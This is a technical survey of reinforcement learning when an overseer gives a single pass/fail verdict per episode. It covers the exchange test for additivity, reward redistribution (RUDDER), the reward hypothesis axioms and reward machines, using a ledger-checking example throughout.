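# Episode verdicts that do not decompose into per-step rewards

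## When an episode verdict is a sum of step rewards and when it is not

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions to take. In the standard theory, the agent receives a number, called the reward, after every action, and its goal is to maximize the total. In many tasks, an overseer instead judges the whole attempt as "pass" or "fail". When that verdict depends on how the actions fit together, no assignment of rewards to single actions adds up to it.

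The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) uses a version in which each complete run, called an episode, lasts H steps. At each step the agent observes a state and picks an action, and the environment then draws the next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The record of all the states and actions in an episode is a trajectory. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A Markov policy depends only on the current state and the step number, while a general policy may depend on everything that has happened so far in the episode. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, and the value of a policy is its average return.

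Theorists evaluate a learner by its regret, which is the total value it loses over all its episodes by not playing the best policy from the start. If the best policy earns an average of 9 points per episode and the learner's current policy earns an average of 6, the episode adds 3 to the regret. When regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero.

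Step rewards take a lot of work to collect because someone has to think about every step. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, describe a self-driving car for which a person must assign a numerical score to every state and action. The person may refuse such a "Sisyphean" task or take too long over it. Efroni and colleagues also worry that people rating a user interface may become less patient and more negative as the designer requests more ratings, which would distort the results. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, give the example of a robot that folds a pile of clothes. Anyone can see at the end whether the clothes are folded, although nobody knows what reward a single arm movement deserves. Scoring only the outcome is common in the training of language-model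 agents today. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to that kind of training, calls a single outcome score spread over the whole trajectory "the workhorse" for multi-step agents.

### The exchange test

The verdict y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. It is additive if there are step rewards that sum to y on every trajectory, and holistic otherwise.

Many verdicts on hard tasks can be written as a sum of step rewards. If only the end result counts, and the last state and action show it, the reward can be 1 at the last step for a success and 0 otherwise. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) contrasts chess and tennis, where only the final state matters, with gymnastics and diving, where the whole performance does. Even a judgment of the whole performance can be a sum if the judge marks each element separately, but this may not work when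 the value of one element depends on another.

Two steps are enough to see it. Let the agent choose a or a' at the first step and b or b' at the second, and suppose that the second state does not record the first action. An additive verdict then has the form y(a,b) = r₁(a) + r₂(b), and it follows that

y(a,b) + y(a',b') = y(a,b') + y(a',b),

because the same four rewards appear on both sides. The converse holds as well. If the equation is true for every choice of actions, pick any reference actions a₀ and b₀, set r₁(a) = y(a,b₀) and r₂(b) = y(a₀,b) − y(a₀,b₀), and the two rewards add up to y(a,b). So for two steps the test is exact. In a longer episode, one failed exchange between two steps, with everything else the same, already rules out a sum. The condition on the second state is essential: if that state showed the first action, r₂ could take one value after a and another after a', and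 the equation would no longer follow.

In decision theory, Debreu, Fishburn, and Keeney and Raiffa worked out related conditions between 1959 and 1976, under which a preference over outcomes with several parts can be written as a sum over the parts. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that those results assume the parts can be combined freely, but trajectories don't allow this because many sequences of transitions cannot occur. They therefore state a stronger axiom, additivity. Together with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of rational choice under risk, it is necessary and sufficient for preferences over gambles on trajectories to follow a sum of step rewards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar condition in terms of a coin toss. If two histories are equally likely and later rewards are not discounted, the person whose goal it is must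 not care which history gets an extra step added at its front. The exchange test has the same form. Its equation, with both sides halved, is the condition that a coin toss between (a,b) and (a',b') passes as often as one between (a,b') and (a',b).

### An agent that may check or skip

Suppose an agent enters two payments in a ledger. It can check each amount against the invoice or skip the check, and the screen for the second payment does not show whether the agent checked the first. Three overseers judge the episode by different rules. The strict overseer passes it only if the agent checks both payments. The lenient overseer passes it if the agent checks at least one. The economical overseer passes it only if the agent checks exactly one, because checking neither is careless and checking both takes too long.

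| Pass if the agent checks | check, check | check, skip | skip, check | skip, skip | Exchange test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both payments | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1+0 against 0+0 |
| at least one | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1+0 against 1+1 |
| exactly one | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0+0 against 1+1 |

All three rules fail the test, so all three verdicts are holistic.

A veto, under which one forbidden act fails the episode whatever else the agent does, also cannot be written as a sum of step rewards. With two steps, the arithmetic is the same as for the both-payments rule, with "permitted" in place of "check". The verdicts for the episodes with two permitted acts and with none add up to 1+0, while the verdicts for the two mixed episodes add up to 0+0. With H steps, the verdict is a product of H factors, each equal to 1 if that step is clean and 0 if it is not. Ren and Xie study this product as the all-success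 objective. A penalty per forbidden act does not reproduce it. If the episode starts at 1 and loses 1 for each violation, the total is correct for zero or one violation, but two violations give −1 when the overseer's verdict is still 0.

An agent trained on step rewards can still behave as the overseer wants when the verdict fails the test. For example, one point per check makes "check, check" the best policy, which is what the strict overseer wants, even though the points do not equal the verdicts. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) asks this weaker question of whether some Markov reward can make the acceptable policies score higher than the rest. Two of the paper's small examples match the ledger. For the at-least-one rule, any reward that makes the three acceptable policies equally good makes "skip, skip" equally good too. If the three need only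 beat "skip, skip", without being equal, a lower reward for skipping is enough. No reward works for the exactly-one rule, because the two acceptable policies together earn the same total as the two unacceptable ones, so they cannot both score higher than the unacceptable ones.

The same obstacle arises in larger tasks, such as Abel and colleagues' example of the instruction "always move the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions will do. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a Markov reward can't express this instruction because any policy that mixes the actions of two optimal policies is also optimal. An agent that goes north in one square and east in the next would therefore do as well as one that keeps going in the same direction. Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, in environments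 that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward that made exactly those policies optimal. The experiment shows that such tasks are easy to construct, but not how often an overseer has one in mind, because random sets are a poor sample of what people want from agents.

### Four classes of verdict

The holistic verdicts closest to additive ones are increasing functions of a sum. Steps earn points, and a higher total never turns a pass into a fail. The both-payments and at-least-one rules are examples. If each check earns one point, the pass mark is two for the strict overseer and one for the lenient overseer. The veto is another example, with one point deducted for each violation and a pass mark of zero.

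The word "increasing" is essential to that definition. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of stating an objective and prove that an unrestricted function of a summed reward can express every ordering of policies that an arbitrary function of trajectories can. Their proof chooses the rewards so that no two trajectories have the same total, and the function then looks up the trajectory from its total. The same method works in the ledger if a check on the first payment earns a reward of 2 and a check on the second earns 1. The four possible totals are then 3, 2, 1 and 0, and a function that passes 1 and 2 but fails 0 and 3 gives the exactly-one rule.

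No increasing function of the summed step rewards can produce the economical overseer's verdict. If checking the second payment earned at least as many points as skipping it, "check, check" would have to do at least as well as "check, skip", but "check, check" fails and "check, skip" passes. If skipping earned at least as many points as checking, "skip, skip" would have to do at least as well as "skip, check", but "skip, skip" fails and "skip, check" passes. The economical overseer wants the second payment skipped if the first was checked, and checked if the first was skipped. The strict and lenient overseers are sometimes indifferent about the second payment, when the first has already decided the verdict, but their preference never reverses in this way.

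Applying the exactly-one rule requires remembering only a tally with three settings (no checks yet, one, more than one), however long the episode. Reward machines are the standard tool for verdicts like this, which depend on a finite memory. A reward machine is a finite-state automaton that reads events in the episode and gives rewards according to its current state. *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of an office mail robot with two automaton states. In the first, the robot earns nothing, and picking up the mail moves it to the second, where it earns a reward for delivering the mail.

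Arbitrary verdicts are the furthest from a sum. An overseer who fails any agent for sending the same search query twice must remember every query so far. In the worst case, a verdict is a table with one entry per trajectory. With two actions and 20 steps, that table has more than a million entries, even if the states add no further trajectories. Abel and colleagues cite this growth with the length of the history as a reason to doubt that rewards on whole histories are a reasonable target for learning.

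The classes are only loosely ordered and do not all nest. For example, the verdict "pass if at least half the steps are checks" is an increasing function of a sum, but no automaton with a fixed number of states can compute it for episodes of every length.

### Two readings of a verdict

Even if a verdict rises with some hidden total of points, the overseer's goal is still unclear. It could be the total, in which case the verdict is noisy evidence about it, or the verdict itself, in which case the points are only a way to predict it.

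Efroni and colleagues use the simplest form of the evidence reading, in which the learner sees the noisy sum itself. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025), Du, Winnicki and colleagues apply the same reading to thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback. The probability of a thumbs-up is a logistic (S-shaped) function of the hidden sum, and the agent tries to maximize the expected sum. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) also assumes that a cumulative reward generates the binary outcomes. Chatterji and colleagues use a logistic function too but take the goal reading, so their learner tries to collect as many passes as it can. Ren and Xie treat both cases, first with the outcome as a weaker way of observing an unchanged sum, then as the performance criterion itself.

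The difference changes what the agent should do. Suppose the pass mark is 10 points, and the last step offers either 1 point for certain or a coin toss for 3 points or nothing. The toss is worth 1.5 points on average, so on the evidence reading the agent should always toss. On the goal reading, the choice depends on the score so far. An agent with 9 points should take the certain point and pass, while an agent with 7 should toss, because 1 point would still leave it short of 10. If the state does not show the score, the best policy has to remember it. Chatterji and colleagues stress that the best policy can need this memory even when the score inside their logistic curve is a plain sum over steps. Du and colleagues avoid the need for memory by maximizing the sum, which lets them use Markov policies and ordinary planning methods. They also warn that one cannot directly compare their regret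 bounds with those of Chatterji and colleagues, because Du's bounds measure success by the hidden sum and Chatterji's by the chance of a pass.

Whether a verdict is evidence about a sum of step rewards or is the goal itself depends on the overseer. A passenger's thumbs-up after a drive is plausibly a rough gauge of accumulated comfort, while "nobody was hurt" is the goal itself. The exactly-one rule is harder to read as evidence about a sum, because a pass would not be good evidence for any total of step rewards.

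There are four main responses to a verdict that fails the exchange test. One can give the state more memory so that a step reward exists, fit a sum anyway and accept the error, or learn or optimise the whole-episode judgment directly. When fail verdicts come from violations, one can instead take violations out of the reward and cap the probability that an episode contains one. People who favour different responses disagree about whether overseers judge by adding up the steps, how much damage an additive fit does when they don't, and how many verdicts a learner needs before any of these responses works.

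## The case that a step reward always exists once the state includes the history

In the ledger example, all three overseers' verdicts would be sums of step rewards if the screen for the second payment showed whether the agent had checked the first. One general response to holistic verdicts is to treat a failed exchange test as a sign that the state description leaves something out, and to add the missing information rather than give up on step rewards. If the state contains the whole history of the episode, it contains everything the overseer judged, so a step reward always exists.

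### The verdict as a sum of changes in expectation

The quickest proof is to set the reward to zero at every step before the last and to the verdict at the last step. The last state includes the whole history, so this reward depends only on the current state and action. It defines the task correctly but gives the agent no guidance before the last step. Abel and colleagues distinguish between using reward to define a task and using it as "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn the task, and they study only the first use.

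A more informative reward measures how much each step changes the chance of a pass. Let hₜ be the history up to and including the action at step t, and fix a policy π. Define

Vₜ = E_π[y | hₜ],

the expected verdict if the agent has produced the history hₜ and follows π for the rest of the episode. Before the episode starts, the expected verdict is V₀, the pass rate of π. The reward for step t is

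rₜ = Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁.

When the rewards are added up, each intermediate V appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

r₁ + … + r_H = V_H − V₀ = y − V₀.

The last equality holds because the complete trajectory determines the verdict. The derivation does not restrict how the steps combine, so it covers a veto, the exactly-one rule and an arbitrary table of verdicts.

The lenient overseer passes the episode if the agent checks at least one payment. If π checks each of the two payments independently with probability 1/2, the pass rate is 3/4. Checking the first payment raises the chance of a pass to 1, so the step reward is +1/4. Skipping it lowers the chance to 1/2, so the step reward is −1/4.

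| Episode | First reward | Second reward | Total | Verdict minus 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| check, check | +1/4 | 0 | +1/4 | +1/4 |
| check, skip | +1/4 | 0 | +1/4 | +1/4 |
| skip, check | −1/4 | +1/2 | +1/4 | +1/4 |
| skip, skip | −1/4 | −1/2 | −3/4 | −3/4 |

Checking the second payment has a reward of +1/2 after a skip and 0 after a check, so the reward depends on whether the first payment was checked, which is the fact the original screen hid. For the economical overseer, who wants exactly one check, the same coin tosses give either first action a reward of 0, because the chance of a pass stays at 1/2. Checking the second payment then has a reward of +1/2 after a skip and −1/2 after a check.

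These numbers depend on both the policy and the overseer. Suppose the agent still tosses a coin to decide whether to check the first payment, but now checks the second 90% of the time. The lenient overseer then passes 95% of episodes, a first check earns only +0.05, and a second check after a skip earns +0.1. The overseer's rule hasn't changed, so these rewards don't measure how much the overseer values a check.

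The choice of π does not affect which policies are best, as long as the rewards stay fixed while the agent's policy changes. The rewards on every trajectory sum to the verdict minus the constant V₀, so any new policy's average total is its pass rate minus V₀. Recomputing the rewards for each new policy would make the totals useless for comparison, because every policy averages exactly zero under its own rewards.

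### RUDDER, a learned version

Vₜ is unknown in practice, so a learner has to estimate it from completed episodes. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) does this with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of it. The network predicts the final return at every step, and the change from one prediction to the next becomes that step's reward. An extra reward at the end makes up any difference between the actual return and the sum of these changes. This is an example of reward redistribution, which replaces a single final score with step rewards. RUDDER is meant to speed up learning, because the paper proves that temporal-difference learning, which updates each value estimate from the next one, needs a number of updates that grows exponentially with the delay of the reward.

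The extra reward at the end makes each episode's total reward the same as before redistribution, however poor the network's predictions are. The original and redistributed decision processes are therefore return-equivalent, which means that they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. Return-equivalent processes have the same optimal policies, so a bad redistribution can slow the agent down but can't change which policies are best. The agent may still not find one of those policies, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that convergence to an optimal policy is difficult to prove, because learning can settle on a policy that isn't optimal.

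They call a redistribution optimal if, at every step, the expected sum of the rewards after the immediate one is zero. The agent can then judge an action by its average immediate reward. For a given policy, a redistribution is optimal exactly when the expected reward for each step equals the change in Q-value from the previous step. A Q-value is the expected return after taking a given action in a given state, so this result matches the decomposition into changes of Vₜ.

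The coin-tossing agent in the ledger meets the condition. After it skips the first payment, its second reward is +1/2 or −1/2 with equal probability, so it averages zero. But if the agent learns to check the second payment every time, the average reward after a first skip rises to +1/2. An agent that looked only at immediate rewards would still prefer to check the first payment, because checking earns +1/4 and skipping earns −1/4, although either choice now leads to a pass. RUDDER limits this problem by updating the redistribution as the agent learns, but the network then has to adapt to a changing policy.

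The theorem also assumes a Markov decision process whose only reward comes at the end. For that reward to be Markov, the last state must already store whatever matters from earlier steps. The redistributed reward can then be calculated from just the current and previous states and actions. Without such a state, two neighbouring steps may not be enough. If the agent answers an email between the two payments, we can't tell from the email and the second payment whether it checked the first. The LSTM can store this information for calculating the reward, but the policy also needs it whenever the best action depends on it. RUDDER therefore offers a way to learn step rewards, but it doesn't remove the need for memory.

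If the last state stores enough memory to reveal the outcome, a network may assign all the credit to that state and none to the earlier actions that caused the outcome. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away", and they give the network the differences between consecutive states to counter it.

The experiments in the 2018 paper used small artificial tasks and Atari games. One task resembles the lenient overseer's rule. If an agent on a 31-by-31 grid had visited a bomb at any time during the episode, it had a one-half probability of earning a large reward at the end. It could earn smaller, immediate rewards by running away from the bomb at once. RUDDER learned the task faster than every method it was compared with, and its advantage over some of them appeared to grow exponentially with the delay.

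The Atari results were less one-sided. Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to proximal policy optimization, a widely used training method, and compared it with the original method on 52 games. The version with RUDDER learned faster on average in 32 games and had higher final scores in 29, while the original method finished ahead in the other 23. The improvement was clearest in games with long delays. This is good evidence that redistribution helps with late rewards. However, the scores came from game software, so the experiments don't test how well a network can predict a human overseer's verdict.

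An LSTM needs many episodes to learn from, and in hard tasks an agent may almost never succeed by itself. *Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2022) replaces the LSTM with sequence alignment, which biologists use to find the parts that related proteins share. The method turns a few successful demonstrations into sequences of events, aligns them, and scores how well a new episode follows the shared pattern. The reward for a step is the change in that score. In a simple test where the agent had to fetch a key and open a chest, with only two to ten training episodes, alignment detected 96% of the key events on average, compared with 46% for the LSTM. In the video game Minecraft, an agent trained with ten human demonstrations mined a diamond in 0.1% of attempts, a notable result at the time.

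The alignment score measures how closely an episode resembles known successes, not its chance of passing. Patil and colleagues note that the alignment may fail if the demonstrations follow different strategies, in which case the reward again arrives at the end.

### The reward hypothesis and its fifth axiom

The claim that a suitable reward always exists is older than these methods. Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a numerical signal the agent receives. Bowling and colleagues worked out what conditions a person's preferences must meet for this to hold. They begin with the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, applied to gambles over histories. Completeness requires that, given any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity rules out cycles of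 preference. Independence requires that someone who prefers A to B still does when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third gamble C. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is as good as B.

These four axioms guarantee that every history has a utility u such that the person prefers gambles with higher expected utility. The reward for a transition t after a history h can then be u(h·t) − u(h), where h·t is h followed by t. These rewards add up in the same way as the changes in Vₜ, but u(h) is how good the partial history is as an outcome, while Vₜ forecasts the final verdict and depends on a policy. Bowling and colleagues regard the hypothesis as trivially true in this form, but they add that such a reward generally requires complete memory of the history, so a bounded agent or observer may be unable to compute it.

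For a reward that depends only on the latest transition, they need a fifth axiom, which they call Temporal γ-Indifference. It says that putting a transition t in front of two histories A and B multiplies the difference in their utility by a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)].

If γ(t) is always 1, the axiom reduces to their coin-toss condition for undiscounted rewards. The five axioms together are necessary and sufficient for a Markov reward with a discount that may vary between transitions.

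With variable discounts, a sum of step rewards can reproduce some pass-or-fail verdicts that a plain sum can't, such as the lenient overseer's. Suppose a check on the first payment earns 1 and has a discount of 0, while a skip earns 0 and has a discount of 1. A check on the second payment also earns 1, but it counts only if the agent skipped checking the first. A veto works similarly if every violation has a discount of 0 and the only reward is 1 for a clean last step. In both cases, the discount acts as a small memory of whether the verdict is already decided. Ending the episode once it is decided would have the same effect.

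No discount rescues the exactly-one rule. Let A be "skip the second payment" and B be "check the second payment". After a check on the first payment, A passes and B fails, so the axiom gives

γ(check) [u(A) − u(B)] = 1,

and u(A) must be greater than u(B). After a skip, A fails and B passes, so

γ(skip) [u(A) − u(B)] = −1,

and u(A) must be less than u(B). No utilities satisfy both equations. Bowling and colleagues identify the fifth axiom as the one that Abel and colleagues' version of this task violates. They add that later work by Abel and others resolves the example with a simple construction of a new state. In the ledger, it is enough to split the second state into "first payment checked" and "first payment skipped".

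### Goals that a longer history does not capture

Supporters of richer states can accept most of the impossibility results, because those results hold the state fixed. Abel and colleagues prove theirs for three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies and an ordering of trajectories. They provide algorithms that either construct a suitable Markov reward or show that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm compares how often those policies visit each state with how often policies that differ from them by a single action do. Someone could add memory to the state and rerun the algorithm until it finds a reward, but the number of states can grow exponentially when they record the whole history, and the running time can then grow exponentially too.

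Even then, a step reward can't express some goals. Skalse and Abate prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that when an objective combines the average returns of several rewards, a single Markov reward can express it only if the combination amounts to a weighted sum. They also prove that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, a Markov reward can't express attitudes to risk that depend nonlinearly on the return, such as preferring 5 points for certain to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Including history in the state helps with risk, because if the state stores the running total, each step can earn f(new total) − f(old total), where f is a function that flattens out as the total rises.

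Including the history in the state does not help with an objective such as raising the lower of two average returns. Suppose one policy has average returns of 1 and 0, and another has 0 and 1. The lower average is 0 for each policy, but 1/2 for an agent that tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between them. Any scoring of histories that gives the two policies the same average score must also give that score to the coin toss, so it cannot rank the coin toss higher, as the objective does.

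Subramani and colleagues give an even simpler example. Someone wants a certain trajectory to occur with probability at least 1/2 and does not care how far above 1/2 it goes. Under any score that favours the trajectory, making it more likely is always better, even above 1/2. In their ranking of formalisms, arbitrary functions of trajectories can express everything that reward machines can, and reward machines can express everything that Markov rewards can, but none of the three can express this threshold goal. The ranking considers only policies that ignore the history, and they say that not all of their results carry over to policies that use it.

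Limits on averages cause the same problem. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that must maximize one reward while keeping the average of another at or above zero. The agent prefers an option that meets the limit to one that breaks it. If each is mixed half and half with a third option that meets the limit by a margin, both mixtures may meet it, and the preference can reverse. This reversal violates independence, so no utility on histories can represent the goal. A cap on the probability of violations also applies to the policy as a whole, which is one reason to treat it separately from the reward.

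Several Markov rewards used together can express some tasks that a single one cannot. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several Markov rewards can characterize any set of deterministic policies. Subramani and colleagues explain that a policy counts as acceptable under this approach if its average on every reward reaches a given lower bound. For the economical overseer, one reward could count checks and another could count skips, with a minimum of one each. Among deterministic policies, only the two acceptable ones meet both minimums. However, an agent that tosses a coin for each payment also averages one check and one skip, yet it fails half its episodes.

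These exceptions don't contradict the claim about verdicts, because an overseer who judges one episode at a time gives each history a score, and the pass rate is the average of those scores. The exceptions matter when a designer wants the whole collection of episodes to have a property that no single episode can show.

Skalse and Abate's third class of tasks challenges the idea that the history contains everything relevant. Their example is the instruction that an agent always be able to return to its starting state, which concerns what the agent could have done as well as what it did. A record of a deleted file may look the same whether or not a backup exists. Any one environment has a Markov reward that ranks policies correctly, but no single reward does so in all environments unless the task depends on the environment only superficially. The designer would have to know in advance which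 states allow a return, and a longer record of the agent's actions doesn't generally show which ones do.

### When the state is the whole text so far

A language-model agent's state can be the entire text so far, including its instructions, its own output and the results of its tool calls. Each state then has exactly one history, so the possible episodes form a tree. Skalse and Abate mention trees as an exception to their theorem about risk, because in a tree a designer can choose rewards that transform the return in any way. They give the exception little weight because constructing these rewards takes detailed knowledge of the environment.

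If the state is the whole transcript, every verdict based on the transcript is Markov, including the exactly-one rule and the rule against sending the same search query twice. This doesn't hold for a verdict based on file changes that the agent made but the transcript doesn't show. If the agent's software cuts or summarizes old text, the remaining text may also lack information that the verdict depends on.

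Expected verdicts are hard to estimate because almost no state occurs twice. Suppose an agent attempts the same task 100 times and passes 60 times. All the episodes start from the same instructions, so the natural estimate of V₀ is 0.6. Soon each episode contains text that no other episode shares, and from there the only evidence about its expected verdict is its own verdict. The estimate therefore jumps from 0.6 to 1 in a passing episode, or to 0 in a failing one, and stays there. If the first step already makes each text unique, that step gets the whole reward of +0.4 or −0.6 and every later step gets 0. These rewards sum to the verdict minus V₀, but they don't identify which step mattered. The learner might as well apply the undivided verdict to the whole episode, as policy-gradient methods can.

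Running the agent many times from the same intermediate text gives better estimates, but it takes a lot of computation. If the chance of a pass is near 1/2, 100 continuations estimate it with a standard error of 0.05, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.07, so a step that raises the chance by five percentage points would be hard to distinguish from noise. Even at this precision, an episode of 50 steps would need about 5,000 further runs, each with its own verdict. Someone would also have to restore the environment to its earlier condition before each run, which is impossible if the agent has already sent an email to a stranger.

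The alternative is a predictor that generalizes from one text to another, as RUDDER's network does from one game to another. Its errors then become rewards, so if the prediction changes at a step that had no effect, the agent receives credit or blame it did not earn. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn about such spurious rewards. They expect an LSTM to produce fewer of them than a network without memory, but they also report that LSTMs have trouble with very long sequences. The correction at the end fixes the total but not the credit for individual steps.

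Prediction is easier when many histories count as the same state. For the exactly-one rule, the state can consist of just the current screen and the three-way tally of checks, so two episodes with no sentence in common can contribute to the same estimate.

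## Reward machines as a compact memory of the episode

The exactly-one rule needs only its three-way tally, but for other verdicts someone has to work out what the memory must contain. If the overseer can write the rule down, the memory's contents can be derived from it. Otherwise, a learner has to infer them from judged episodes, which is much harder.

### From a written rule to a finite memory

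*Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) introduced what is now called the non-Markovian reward decision process. The next state depends only on the current state and action, as in a Markov decision process, but the reward may depend on every state so far. In the paper's example, a robot earns a reward for delivering coffee only if someone asked for it earlier.

Nobody can list such rewards for each history separately, because there are infinitely many histories. Bacchus and colleagues therefore attach rewards to formulas in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about when things happen. Their formulas describe only the present and the past. Besides "and", "or" and "not", the logic has operators for "at the previous step", "at some point so far", "at every point so far" and "since". The agent receives a formula's reward at every state where the formula is true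 of the history. The choice of formula specifies details that a goal alone leaves open. For example, "the coffee is here now" gives a reward at every step while the coffee is there, but "the coffee is here now and never was before" gives a reward only once.

The agent can evaluate a formula without the whole history. "No deletion at any point so far" is true now exactly when the latest step was not a deletion and the statement was true one step ago. "A check at some point so far" is true now exactly when the latest step was a check or the statement was true one step ago. Bacchus and colleagues call this kind of rewriting "regression".

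Suppose an overseer passes a ledger session if the agent makes at least one check and deletes nothing. As a formula, the rule is "a check at some point so far, and no deletion so far". A deletion makes the formula false. A check makes it true if there was no earlier deletion. Any other step leaves its truth value unchanged. The memory therefore needs to record whether the formula held one step ago and whether a deletion has occurred. Since the formula can't hold after a deletion, only three of the four combinations are possible.

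Bacchus and colleagues give an algorithm that automates this kind of construction. It adds the relevant memory to each state to produce an ordinary Markov decision process whose optimal policies are also optimal for the original problem.

### A machine with three states

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, write the memory directly as an automaton, an idea they first published in 2018. A reward machine has a finite set of states, including a start state and possibly terminal states. A labelling function maps each environment transition, from state s through action a to state s′, to a set of events from a fixed vocabulary, such as {check} or {deletion}. A transition function gives the next machine state from the current one and these events. An output function gives the reward, as a number in a simple reward machine and as a reward function of s, a and s′ in the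 general version.

The rule "at least one check and no deletion" needs three machine states.

| Machine state | After a check | After a deletion | After anything else | Reward if the session ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | checked | failed for good | nothing yet | 0 |
| checked | checked | failed for good | checked | 1 |
| failed for good | failed for good | failed for good | failed for good | 0 |

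Every output before the end is 0, so the labelling function must also report when the session ends. If one step contains both a check and a deletion, the deletion determines the next state.

The agent now chooses its action based on the pair (s,u), where s is the screen and u is the machine state. When it takes action a, the environment draws the next screen s′ with probability p(s′|s,a), as before. The machine then moves to the single state u′ that its transition function gives for u and the events of that step, so the pair (s′,u′) also has probability p(s′|s,a). Neither these probabilities nor the reward depends on anything before the current pair, so the product of the task and the machine is an ordinary Markov decision process. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that a policy for the product earns the same expected return in the original task.

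Standard learning methods then apply without changes. Q-learning, for example, keeps an estimate q(s,u,a) of the return after taking action a in the pair (s,u). After each step it moves the estimate a little towards

r + γ max q(s′,u′,a′),

where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and the maximum is over the next action a′. Q-learning converges to an optimal policy if the process is Markov, the step sizes shrink suitably and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. If the state were only the screen, the same final check would earn 1 in a clean session and 0 after a deletion. The estimate would then be an average that depends on how often the agent happens to delete things.

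With 100 screens, the product has 300 pairs, or 6,000 if the state also includes the step number in a 20-step session. If the agent has five actions and any screen can follow any other, there are about 2 × 10⁵³ possible histories of 20 screens and the 19 actions between them (100²⁰ × 5¹⁹).

An agent that knows the reward machine can also learn more from each step. The machine state has no effect on the environment, so a step taken in the state "nothing yet" also shows what would have happened in "checked" or "failed for good". Toro Icarte and colleagues use this to update the estimates for all the machine states at once. An agent whose state is the whole history would learn about only one history from the same step.

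A reward machine has finitely many states, so it cannot keep an unlimited count, such as how many times the agent has reached a state. If episodes have at most H steps, H+1 machine states are enough for a counter, but other kinds of memory grow faster. To fail any agent that repeats one of 20 possible search queries, a machine needs a state for each possible set of queries used so far, or more than a million states. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses pushdown automata, which add a stack to the finite set of states. A stack can record how far the number of checks is above or below the number of other steps, which the rule "at least half the steps are checks" requires.

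Someone also has to supply the labelling function. A check is easy to detect if the agent has to press a button marked "check". If the agent works in free text, deciding whether it really compared the amount with the invoice takes judgment, and any mistake sends the machine to the wrong state. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) addresses such labelling errors.

### Learning the machine from experience

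When the reward rule isn't given, the agent has to learn the reward machine as well as the policy. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, Gaon and Brafman (2020) start with an agent that has no extra memory. It runs an ordinary reinforcement learning method and records each history and whether it earned the reward. A standard program for learning automata then searches for one that accepts the rewarded histories and rejects the others. The agent adds the automaton's state to its own and continues learning, revising the automaton as new histories come in.

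Two histories can share a machine state if every possible continuation would get the same verdict after both. The L* algorithm, which Angluin published in 1987, uses this fact. L* asks a teacher whether a particular sequence is acceptable, which is called a membership query. Once it has a candidate automaton, it asks whether the candidate is right, which is called an equivalence query. If the candidate is wrong, the teacher replies with a counterexample. For the ledger rule, the important verdicts are these:

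| Session so far | Verdict if it stops | Verdict if one check follows |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | fail | pass |
| check | pass | pass |
| deletion | fail | fail |

L* starts with only the verdicts in the middle column, which are the same for a deletion as for an empty session. Its first candidate therefore has two states and lets a later check make up for a deletion. The counterexample "delete, check" makes L* add the last column, and the three rows then differ. If the possible actions are "check", "delete" and "anything else", 17 verdicts on sessions of at most three steps are enough to determine every transition.

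The number of queries L* needs is polynomial in the size of the smallest correct automaton. But Gaon and Brafman's agent has to answer a membership query by producing the sequence. That was easy in their simplest task, where the agent only chose among a few levers, and L* did much better there than evidence-driven state merging (EDSM), the other learner they tested. EDSM starts from a tree of all recorded histories and merges branches that don't contradict each other.

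The results were different on a 5-by-5 grid where a robot moved in the intended direction only 60% of the time and its attempts to pick up fruit failed 40% of the time. One reward was for picking up fruit after cleaning all the stains. The robot often could not reproduce the sequences in L*'s queries, and if it failed too many times, the program recorded a negative answer. L* produced a large automaton that overfitted the map. R-max builds a model of the environment and treats unexplored actions as rewarding. Combined with EDSM, it reached a reasonably good policy after about 8 million steps, compared with about 2 million when it had the correct automaton from the start.

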